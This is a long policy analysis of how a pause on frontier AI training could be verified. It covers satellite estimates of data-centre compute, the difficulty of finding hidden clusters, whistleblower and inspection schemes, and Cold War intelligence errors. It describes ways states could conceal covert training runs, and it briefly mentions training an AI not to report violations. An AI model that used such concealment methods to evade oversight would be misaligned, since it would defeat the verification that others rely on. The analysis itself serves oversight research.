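A chip is too small to see from space, but its cooling equipment is not. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and a data centre has to get rid of that heat outdoors. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used this to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia:

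1. They bought high-resolution satellite images and identified the buildings. One zone had few cooling towers, so they excluded it as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings remained.
2. They counted the cooling units and estimated, from their type and size, how much heat they could remove. This implied room for 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment.
3. They looked for signs that the buildings were working. Water vapour hung above one cooling tower, and moving fans left coloured ghosts in some images. Three buildings appeared to be in operation.
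4. They estimated which chips Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
5. They converted these to 81,000 H100-equivalents, counting each 910C as 0.76. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory page on the site, adds the construction history, based on seven high-resolution images and a September 2026 local government notice that work on the fourth building was complete. Epoch AI assumes that the racks are about 76% full, based on a reported figure for the area, so it expects the four buildings to use 216 MW, although their cooling could support 286 MW.

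SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity. At equal efficiency, it could do 90 days of Horinger's work in under a week. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The 7% figure compares two sites, not two countries, and is a poor guide to how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Kimi K3 came within months of the American frontier despite China's shortage of chips, perhaps with help from distillation and chips abroad. The figure is more useful for estimating how fast Chinese developers could advance using only chips in China.

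Analysts can also use Epoch AI's production figures to check a rival's claims. In July, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) covered a report that Z.ai had finished a 1,000 MW site using only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. If it had as many chips per megawatt as Horinger, the full site would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That would take some 630,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 70% of all those Huawei had sold by the end of March. Z.ai could have used other Chinese chips, but the most likely explanation is that the building was mostly empty. An American analyst who assumed that all the announced megawatts were powering chips would have overestimated the company's computing power several times over.

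Satellite images can expose such exaggeration. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the developer Khazna's announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna might have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the planned opening also slipped from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

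The study's other case is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, which shows how much a Chinese analyst could learn about an American company. The local utility had published an annotated satellite image giving the capacity of two substations. Later images showed a third substation of similar size, so an observer could guess that the site would get about 150 MW more. The utility confirmed this. In April 2025 an aerial photograph showed 35 gas turbines there, although xAI's permits covered 15. After complaints, the company removed the extra ones.

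The power estimates were less precise. Epoch AI's cooling model estimated between 200 and 500 MW for Colossus, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that some Amazon designs may have no clearly visible cooling equipment, and that clouds can block the view. It considers ordinary satellite images better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, because little changes outside once the building is open.

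Thermal images might help in the search for finished data centres. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists treats this method as a subject for future research, so it is too early to rely on it.

### Sites that nobody has declared

Horinger, Ajman and Colossus were all publicly known before anyone examined the pictures. Finding a site that its owner wants to keep secret is much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how far this is possible, using Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

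Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

This limit is very loose. A million H100s could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, three times the limit used above. The million-chip limit may also be too low, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. A government could set up a secret project with chips from a company whose purchases were all on record, and none of those chips would be among the missing million.

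The size of a site largely determines whether outsiders can find it:

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Detection if nobody hides the site | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers | Likely | 3 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Mostly possible | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder | 3 × 10^24 |
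| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign outside | 3 × 10^23 |

The evidence that detection drops below 10 MW comes from one study, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is very limited, and add that intelligence agencies may do better. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even large sites without knowing where to look. These assessments may differ partly because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than choosing which of a country's buildings to photograph.

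A government could afford to buy images of every known large data centre in China. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023. A recent high-resolution image costs up to several thousand dollars, so one of each site would cost a few million dollars at most. But the images would cover only the known sites, and it would take a lot of work to decide which buildings hold AI chips, as Horinger's three zones of nearly identical buildings show.

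Analysts could also search electricity records, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run constantly, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. A data centre that draws only 0.1 MW is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary business customers. The records also belong to the utilities, so a foreign analyst would need the rival's cooperation or a source inside the utility.

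Concealment makes every method less reliable. A state might put a data centre inside a facility used for another purpose, or divide the chips among several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A large site employs many people, and one of them may reveal information that satellites can't capture.

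Whether a rival could use such a site to break a pause depends on the pause's compute limit. The proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^27 needs about 320,000 H100s, which would be very hard to hide. A run of 10^24 needs about 320, which would fit in a few shipping containers. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach 10^27 but nine days to reach 3 × 10^24. A lower limit therefore covers more of the dangerous training, but violations are much easier to hide.

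Controlling new chips would be easier than finding old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the essential lithography machines. If an agreement tracked every chip from the factory, a secret project could use only chips made before the agreement began. The world's stock is growing so fast that a million hidden chips would soon be a small share of it. But better algorithms would let the project do more with those chips, and tracking Huawei's production would require Beijing's consent.

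### The claim about Beijing Military City

The Chinese military is building a complex about 30 km south-west of Beijing that covers about 1,500 acres, at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. AsiaNews (2025), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that US intelligence believes it will be a wartime command centre. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* describes about 100 cranes at work and underground facilities connected by tunnels.

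Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank and editor of the China-Russia Report, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex might also hide a huge AI data centre. His article is from 14 August 2025 or later, because it mentions a podcast interview that War on the Rocks' *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race with China?* (2025) dates to that day.

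Webster argues that a military headquarters would explain the tight security, that the site has room to grow, and that a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He adds that a single large campus is better for training than several distant ones, because the chips lose less time communicating. He reports "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at the site, but calls his review preliminary and non-specialist.

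His reasons show that the complex would be a convenient place for a secret data centre, but they would apply almost as well to any large, guarded military site near water. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, or half an acre. Even 100,000 would need only about 5 acres at that density, so China would hardly need a 1,500-acre site to hide them.

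Webster also points out that a government with a secret AI programme would try to conceal the evidence. Finding nothing therefore counts for little against his claim, but the same could be said of any other closed site in China. Electricity would be a better test. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 100 MW day and night, and although a lake might disguise some of the heat, it would not hide the power lines and substations. Webster's suggestion would deserve serious attention if pictures showed a power supply far larger than a command centre could use, but he reports no such supply.

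## Spies, defectors, whistleblowers and leaks

Satellite images of Horinger can show how much cooling its buildings have, but not what the chips inside are computing or who ordered the work. Human sources and intercepted communications are the main way to find that out, along with what a training run is for and what a rival's leaders have decided and intend to do.

Suppose American analysts see a Chinese data centre running at full power two months into a pause. It might be serving a chatbot or training a new model. A message from a manager asking for 20,000 more chips to finish pretraining would be better evidence of which it was doing than another year of satellite images. It might also show whether Beijing had ordered the run or a company had started it without telling anyone, which would matter a good deal to a president deciding whether to end the pause.

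*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the employees who would know about different violations. The officials who ordered a secret run, the engineers who carried it out and anyone who faked the records would all know about it. If the run took place in an undeclared data centre, so would builders, guards, suppliers of chips and electricity, and staff in finance, procurement and law. The sites hardest to find from above may therefore have the most potential informants.

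OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of n people independently has a probability q of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The values of q here are invented:

| People who know | Each reports with probability 0.1% | Each reports with probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 287 | 25% | 94% |
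| 1,254 | 71% | Over 99% |

The formula overstates how well the method works, because a government planning to cheat would choose a few loyal people and watch them closely, lowering both n and q. Baker and colleagues also expect n to fall as AI takes over engineering work, although builders, maintenance staff and managers would remain. They suggest requiring AIs that do engineering work to report violations. A violator could train an AI not to report, but a human would have to do that training and might disclose it.

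OpenAI's restart in October is a reason not to assume a high q. Many employees must have known for 22 days that training had resumed, and apparently none of them told the press. But they had no agreement to defend, and people who knew of a treaty violation might behave differently.

### Four kinds of source

The table gives general tendencies. Laws differ between countries, and the quality of a source depends heavily on the individual.

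| Source | Access | Delay | Ease of deception | Legality for a state | Legality for a firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited agents | Whatever their jobs allow; they can answer follow-up questions | Often years to recruit, then days or weeks per report | High if the rival discovers them and controls what they report | Illegal where they work; usually authorised by the spying state | Illegal if they take trade secrets |
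| Intercepted communications | Orders, purchases and private doubts, on channels the interceptor can read | Hours to weeks, longer if encrypted | Moderate; a false conversation has to fit many real ones | Usually authorised at home, illegal in the target country | Illegal |
| Defectors and whistleblowers | Sometimes deep, but limited to what one person saw | They choose when to speak, perhaps years later | Moderate; they may exaggerate, or the rival may have sent them | Generally legal to listen, though the source may be breaking secrecy laws | Legal to read what they publish; risky to accept confidential files |
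| Staff moving between companies | Methods, plans and mood up to their last day | Months, and the knowledge soon goes out of date | Low, though they may misremember or hold a grudge | Legal to interview volunteers | Legal to hire them, illegal to use their old employer's trade secrets |

A state can check several of these sources against each other. This matters most for recruited agents, because a rival that has turned one can use them to supply the reassurance its opponent hopes for. American agencies unknowingly relied on double agents more than once during the Cold War. Defectors have been more useful for exposing programmes that inspectors missed, including the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme.

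A firm can use far fewer of these sources. The competitor clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies require strong evidence, but a firm may not lawfully use the sources most likely to provide it about an unreleased model. It can hire a rival's former engineer, but it would take a legal risk by asking what the rival was training when the engineer left.

Recruited agents have no protection comparable to what some treaties give national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and interception systems). Scher notes that arms control agreements from SALT I to New START authorise these means and forbid the parties to interfere with them.

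### Flyorov and the silent journals

Observers can also detect a secret research project by noticing what is no longer published. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. In 1942, while serving as an air force officer, he got hold of some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared and concluded that Western physicists were working on a bomb and keeping all their results secret.

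Flyorov sent calculations and a sketch of a bomb to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor in Leningrad. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work in the Soviet Union. In 1943 the authorities recalled him from military service to do nuclear research.

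Soviet spies had discovered the Western bomb effort before Flyorov wrote the letter that is often credited with starting the Soviet project, and it's unclear whether Stalin ever saw that letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that intelligence sources revealed large British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Scientific Russia likewise attributes Flyorov's recall to intelligence confirming the Western project. Flyorov reached the right conclusion from library research, but the spies probably did more to persuade the state to act.

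Flyorov's method could also show only that a project existed, not how far it had got. German fission research had gone quiet too, but a Soviet mission to Germany that Flyorov later joined found that the German project had not advanced very far. From the journals alone, he could not have distinguished Germany, which never built a bomb, from the United States, which was three years from having one.

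The inference worked because physicists normally published. When Leo Szilard, an early advocate of keeping chain-reaction research secret, tried to patent his ideas, British scientists suspected that he wanted money, and they found scientific secrecy "entirely alien" (Physics Today, 1976). So when the whole field stopped publishing at once, a government order was by far the most likely explanation.

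AI companies, by contrast, routinely withhold results. Baker and colleagues observe that leading companies increasingly use proprietary algorithms. A laboratory might stop publishing because a competitor would copy the method, because the results could help attackers, or because its best-known authors have left. A secret government project is another possible cause, but not the most common one.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a secret project at 20% before noticing the silence, and such a project would cause silence 90% of the time. If researchers without a secret project fell silent only 5% of the time, as might have been true of fission in 1942, the silence raises the chance of a secret project to 82%. If they fall silent 60% of the time, which is more like commercial AI, the chance rises only to 27%.

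During a pause that covered research, a lack of publications would be even weaker evidence of secret work. Researchers would stop publishing work that the agreement banned, and Scher's proposals include having inspectors review controlled research before publication. A laboratory would therefore publish less whether it obeyed the rules or moved its work to a secret site.

An analyst might learn more from several well-known researchers dropping out of public view within a few months than from one laboratory's silence. Such disappearances were suggested earlier as a clue to secret Chinese projects. Scher points out that the IAEA already collects open scientific literature, and thinks the same could easily be done for AI. Scher expects this to catch mainly people who break the rules openly, for instance by publishing banned research on principle.

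### Proposals for informants and intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement on AI. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use security features in chips or devices attached to them, and need a good deal of research before anyone could rely on them. The first three could start sooner because governments have used them for decades.

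Their whistleblower programme goes well beyond a telephone line. Ordinary encryption does not protect someone whose computer is bugged or who works in front of a camera, so the programme relies on meetings in person:

1. The country under inspection declares what its AI chips have been doing.
2. It regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors have secured. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so that a long visit does not give a whistleblower away.
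3. Employees check the declarations about their own work on a computer. Representatives of both sides supervise, but neither can see the screen.
4. Employees may report a mismatch, within limits that both sides have agreed in advance.

Because of the third step, employees could expose a secret project without knowing about it. An engineer might notice that a declaration assigns 5,000 chips to a job that used 500. A government could send impostors, so inspectors would check visitors' publication records and whether they knew what their jobs required. The impostors might also report the deception. Baker and colleagues concede that a state could still defeat the programme by dividing up the work and choosing loyal staff.

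Rewards for whistleblowers might help. Scher would model them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Fines fund the American program, but a government that broke a pause would be unlikely to pay any, so the parties would need a separate fund. Money also attracts false accusations. Baker and colleagues would therefore reward only independently confirmable reports, but confirmation takes time, and a leader that has paused may have only a few months.

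Interviews can expose lies even when people intend to reveal nothing, because people who have agreed to lie may contradict each other. Interviewers could also use lie detectors, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better ones, since governments could abuse them. Scher lists polygraphs as a candidate method and thinks even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation, but acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool. An honest but nervous engineer could fail a polygraph, so a failed test would be a poor reason to end a pause.

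National intelligence agencies don't need the rival's permission to gather evidence. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. They suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, because each would want to expose the other. But each would also have reason to exaggerate, and a third country could seldom check the secret evidence.

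One draft treaty accepts this kind of intelligence gathering as part of the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The agreement would support both countries' independent efforts to verify compliance. Intelligence and police agencies would help to locate chips through methods including whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and the research ban would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

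The draft would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even 100 of them in a building would be hard to recognize from outside, so satellites would be almost useless and enforcement would depend heavily on informants, financial records and supply-chain tracking.

Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 mechanisms, eight of them aimed at covert projects. It estimates that the researchers who matter for frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for agencies to concentrate on. Agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals in financial records, and interview researchers and people close to them. International judges could issue search warrants, which might work because researchers tend to write down their ideas and experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets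 its members demand short-notice inspections of any site, but no member has ever done so. An inspection right would not shorten detection time if invoking it were too politically damaging.

Another proposal is to run sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret AI project and see who accepts. Police use this method against drug dealers and terrorists. It could backfire between rival states, because a Chinese agency that discovered an American sting might reasonably report that the United States was staffing a secret project. Each government would have to tell the other, or at least a shared inspectorate, about its stings without alerting the targets.

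Scher expects the search to become harder once AI can do most AI research. A covert project would then need chips but few human experts, and AI systems are much easier to copy and hide than researchers, so a watch list of tens of thousands of people would lose much of its value.

### When inspection threatens security

Access that lets a rival confirm a pause could also help it end the pause on better terms. Someone allowed into a data centre to check that training has stopped might copy the model's weights, learn the developer's training methods, or identify targets for a missile strike. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control in general. A deal needs enough transparency to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side being watched. When no level of monitoring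 satisfies both conditions, the two sides keep arming even if both would prefer a deal.

Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this conflict in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The theory allows for exceptions such as START. Satellites could count missiles in silos without anyone entering them, so checking that part of the treaty revealed relatively little.

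The earlier example shows this conflict in months. The leader had a 7-month lead and needed 6 months to detect a violation and respond, which left 1 month to spare. If inspectors cut detection from 3 months to 1, the margin rises to 3 months. But if the inspectors also bring home training methods that let the rival catch up 2 months sooner, the margin falls back to 1 month, and any larger leak would leave the leader worse off than without inspectors. If they stole the weights of the leader's best model, they could wipe out almost the entire lead.

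China would lose less from the theft of a model that was behind the American one, particularly if it had already published the weights. China might worry more about revealing where its data centres are or how few working chips they contain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept that verification under their draft treaty risks leaking sensitive information, but consider the race to superintelligence more dangerous.

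The usual reply to Coe and Vaynman is that inspectors' access can be limited. Inspectors could receive a yes or no instead of the underlying data. Under one of Scher's proposals, an AI system would read a company's code and tell inspectors only about possible violations. It would be hard to ensure that the system has seen all the relevant code and that nobody has tricked or sabotaged it. Baker and colleagues also suggest agreeing on the questions that inspectors may ask employees. Employees could then tell their employer if an inspector asked about trade secrets.

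Sharing the work with a third party might reduce the conflict further, because a third party has less reason to steal a model than the rival does. But it would lack a major power's intelligence service and might take longer to set up. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

These replies are persuasive for declared data centres, where both sides know what to check and can agree on a narrow question, but less so for undeclared ones. To rule out Webster's suggestion that the military complex near Beijing hides an AI cluster, inspectors would have to look around a wartime command centre, which China would refuse whether or not it was hiding chips there. Whistleblowers and spies are most valuable in such places because they can report on a site without the rival having to open it to inspectors.

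### What China and the United States can learn about each other

The best-documented case of an insider taking AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors say he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking technology and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he founded a company in China that proposed to train large models. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, almost two years after the uploads began.

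In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the theft "a calculated breach of trust" for the benefit of China. But on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

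The trade-secret convictions stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

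Sources that call Ding a convicted Chinese spy are therefore out of date. The case still shows that one employee could copy large numbers of valuable files for a year. It is weaker evidence that China gained anything, since his lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them", as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. The files would also have been more useful for building a supercomputer than for finding out whether Google had paused. Even with thousands of pages of documents and an 11-day trial, prosecutors could not prove whom Ding meant to help. An intelligence estimate does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, but analysts usually have far less evidence about a person's intentions than that court did.

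One prosecution is also a poor measure of how much each country spies on the other, because the public record consists mostly of failed espionage that a government chose to announce. American prosecutors publish indictments, but a successful American agent inside a Chinese laboratory would stay secret, as would a successful Chinese agent at Google.

Public sources show the imbalance better. A Chinese analyst can read what more than two dozen people told Axios about the secret models at Anthropic and OpenAI, follow the companies' public arguments about safety, and study American court records. American analysts have no comparable flow of leaks from DeepSeek or Moonshot, let alone from the officials who oversee them. They have the weights of most leading Chinese models, which reveal a lot about what Chinese developers can build but very little about what Beijing has decided.

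China probably learns more about American decisions from public sources than the United States learns about Chinese ones. American interception of Chinese communications may make up some of the difference, but nobody outside the agencies can say how much. If the imbalance is real, the United States needs inspectors and whistleblowers more than China does, and China has less reason to allow them. American negotiators might have to offer something else in return, such as access to chips.

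## The bomber gap and the missile gap

For most of the 1950s the United States had no spy with access to the Soviet missile programme and no satellite that could photograph Soviet territory. Its intelligence agencies still had to forecast how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would have several years later, and they forecast far too many of both. The "bomber gap" was the belief, strongest from 1955 to 1957, that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers. The "missile gap" was the same belief about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and it lasted from 1957 to 1961.

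These mistakes are easier to study than most because the CIA and the State Department have published many of the original National Intelligence Estimates. The Director of Central Intelligence submitted each estimate on behalf of all the agencies, and any agency that disagreed could say so in a footnote. Readers can therefore check which agencies were wrong, by how much, and what reasons they gave.

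### From ten aircraft to 800

The Soviet Union first showed the Bison, a jet bomber roughly comparable to the American B-52, at the 1954 May Day parade in Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same 10 Bisons seem to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations at an air display in 1955. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts took that to mean up to 40 in all, since some of any air force's planes are always under repair or elsewhere. The Soviet Union apparently had only the 10. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog, instead describes ten bombers of two types passing the stand six times. In July 1955 the Soviet Union also displayed three Bears, which were propeller-driven heavy bombers.

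Inferring a huge production programme from 40 aircraft contributed more to the error than counting 10 aircraft as 40. In 1954 the agencies had expected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by the same date, although it put the numbers then in service at about 40 and 35. The agencies wrote that they could not estimate the planned size of the Soviet force "with a confidence that satisfies us", so they relied partly on how many bombers Soviet factories could build and how many they thought Soviet leaders would need.

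In January 1957 the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957) raised the agencies' forecast further, to 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. The Army's intelligence chief objected, citing the production rate. The Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons in October 1956 and would have to add more than 10 a month to reach 500 in the remaining 45 months. Its factories had been building two or three a month for some time. At three a month the total would be 40 + 3 × 45 = 175, close to the bottom of the Army's proposed range of 180 to 500.

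The majority argued that 500 heavy bombers matched what American analysts thought the Soviet Union would need in a nuclear war, and that Soviet industry could build them by giving heavy bombers a larger share of its factories. The main text of the 1956 estimate had warned that the agencies could not say with confidence that the Soviet Union would have the forecast force. The 1957 estimate includes a similar warning only in a footnote, which the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff asked to have added.

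| Date of estimate | Forecast of heavy bombers | Dissents |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | About 100 (jets only) by mid-1959 | – |
| March 1956 | 700 by mid-1959 | – |
| January 1957 | 800 by mid-1960 | Army: 420 to 800 |
| Late 1957 | 400 to 600 in 1960, with tankers | Air Force: tankers are extra; Army and Joint Staff: too high; Navy: 400 |
| 1958 | 100 to 200 in 1960, with tankers | – |
| **Actual, mid-1960** | **About 135, with tankers** | |

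The last figure comes from an August 1960 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The January 1957 forecast was almost six times as high. The 1954 forecast, made before the 1955 display, was much more accurate, so for several years the extra evidence had made the estimates worse.

### Photographs that few people could see

In July 1956 the CIA began flying the U-2, a spy plane that Soviet fighters could not reach, over the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's history of the aircraft (1992), the Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bison bombers. The July photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed none. Because of those photographs, the White House turned down Air Force requests for extra B-52s to "catch up".

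According to the same history, the photographs ended the controversy over Soviet bomber strength, but they can't have ended it inside the agencies, because the forecast of 800 bombers came six months after the flights. The photographs were good evidence of how many Bisons existed in 1956, but they couldn't show how many bombers Soviet factories would build by 1960.

Secrecy also slowed the correction. The CIA's security office gave access to the photographs only to people in particular posts and kept the information out of CIA publications, so many analysts never saw it. In November 1956 the CIA began giving Congress new Bison production figures without naming the source. Some members who didn't know about the U-2 suggested that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money, or that the White House had lowered the new ones to save money.

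The way the agencies worked caused more delay. The CIA's *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-4-56* (1956) lists heavy bomber strength among the questions that had stretched one estimate's negotiation from May to August. By May 1957, CIA staff estimated that 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears were in service, according to *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). The agencies had forecast about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears for that summer. The staff now doubted the figure of 800, but they advised waiting several months for more evidence and did not want to revise one part of a larger military estimate on its own.

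The big cut came in 1958. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son compared that year's estimate with the previous one for the White House. The agencies now believed that the Soviet Union had probably given up on rapidly building up its existing heavy bombers. It had in fact decided to concentrate on missiles.

### Sputnik and the figure of 500

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957. On 4 October a version of the same rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later a committee of outside experts, first chaired by H. Rowan Gaither, gave President Eisenhower a secret report. The Gaither Report warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and building fallout shelters across the country.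 Eisenhower rejected most of the spending, but the alarming parts of the report reached the newspapers in December.

That month the agencies brought forward their estimate for the first operational Soviet ICBMs from 1960 or 1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's briefing notes, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) gives their full conclusions. They defined a first capability as 10 prototype missiles with trained crews. They estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year later and 500 within two or at most three years of reaching that capability, which means between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

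The agencies wrote that they had "arbitrarily" defined a substantial capability as 500 missiles. They believed that the Soviet Union would seek a substantial capability as rapidly as possible, and they calculated that it could produce 500 missiles within three years. Nobody had seen evidence that the Soviet Union planned to build that many. But a reader who combined those statements would infer a forecast of 500 missiles, and in the 1958 estimate the agencies again wrote that the Soviet Union could have 500 in 1962, or possibly 1961.

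Soviet leaders encouraged the impression. In December 1958 a Soviet delegate at talks in Geneva announced that ICBMs were in mass production, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeated the claim in February 1959. In November he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. American officials took this remark very seriously because the Soviet Union had been launching at least one missile a week that autumn. According to a CIA account reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the agency's analysts had accepted in June 1959 that mass production had begun.

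The Soviet Union launched no ICBMs from its main test site between 29 May 1958 and 17 February 1959. The CIA correctly took the nine-month gap as a sign of technical difficulties with the first Soviet ICBM, but the Air Force assumed that testing had stopped because the missile was ready. Both explanations fit the gap, so the CIA and the Air Force could each keep their earlier view.

In the same month as Khrushchev's speech, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told senators that the Soviet Union might have three times as many operational ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s. He added that the gap would be temporary. The newspapers led with the ratio, and Senator Stuart Symington predicted that the real gap would be larger.

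By August 1960 the agencies had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was building ICBMs, and they had not positively identified any launch site apart from the test range. They drew up three illustrative programmes instead of one forecast, and each agency chose the one it found most likely. The Director of Central Intelligence chose the programme with 400 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force chose 700, and the Army and Navy chose 200. The State Department and the Joint Staff expected between 400 and 700.

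The footnotes explain some of the disagreement. The Air Force argued from Soviet doctrine and history that Soviet leaders would want enough missiles to force their will on the United States or destroy it as a world power. The Army answered that the agencies did have important evidence, much of it negative, because nobody had found the launch sites that a large programme would need. The Army wrote that dismissing this evidence as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

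| Made in | For | CIA or agreed figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual or later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 (possible) | Agreed | Agreed | About 4 in 1961 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | About 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 205 to 235 a year later |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 50 | Agreed | About 4 |
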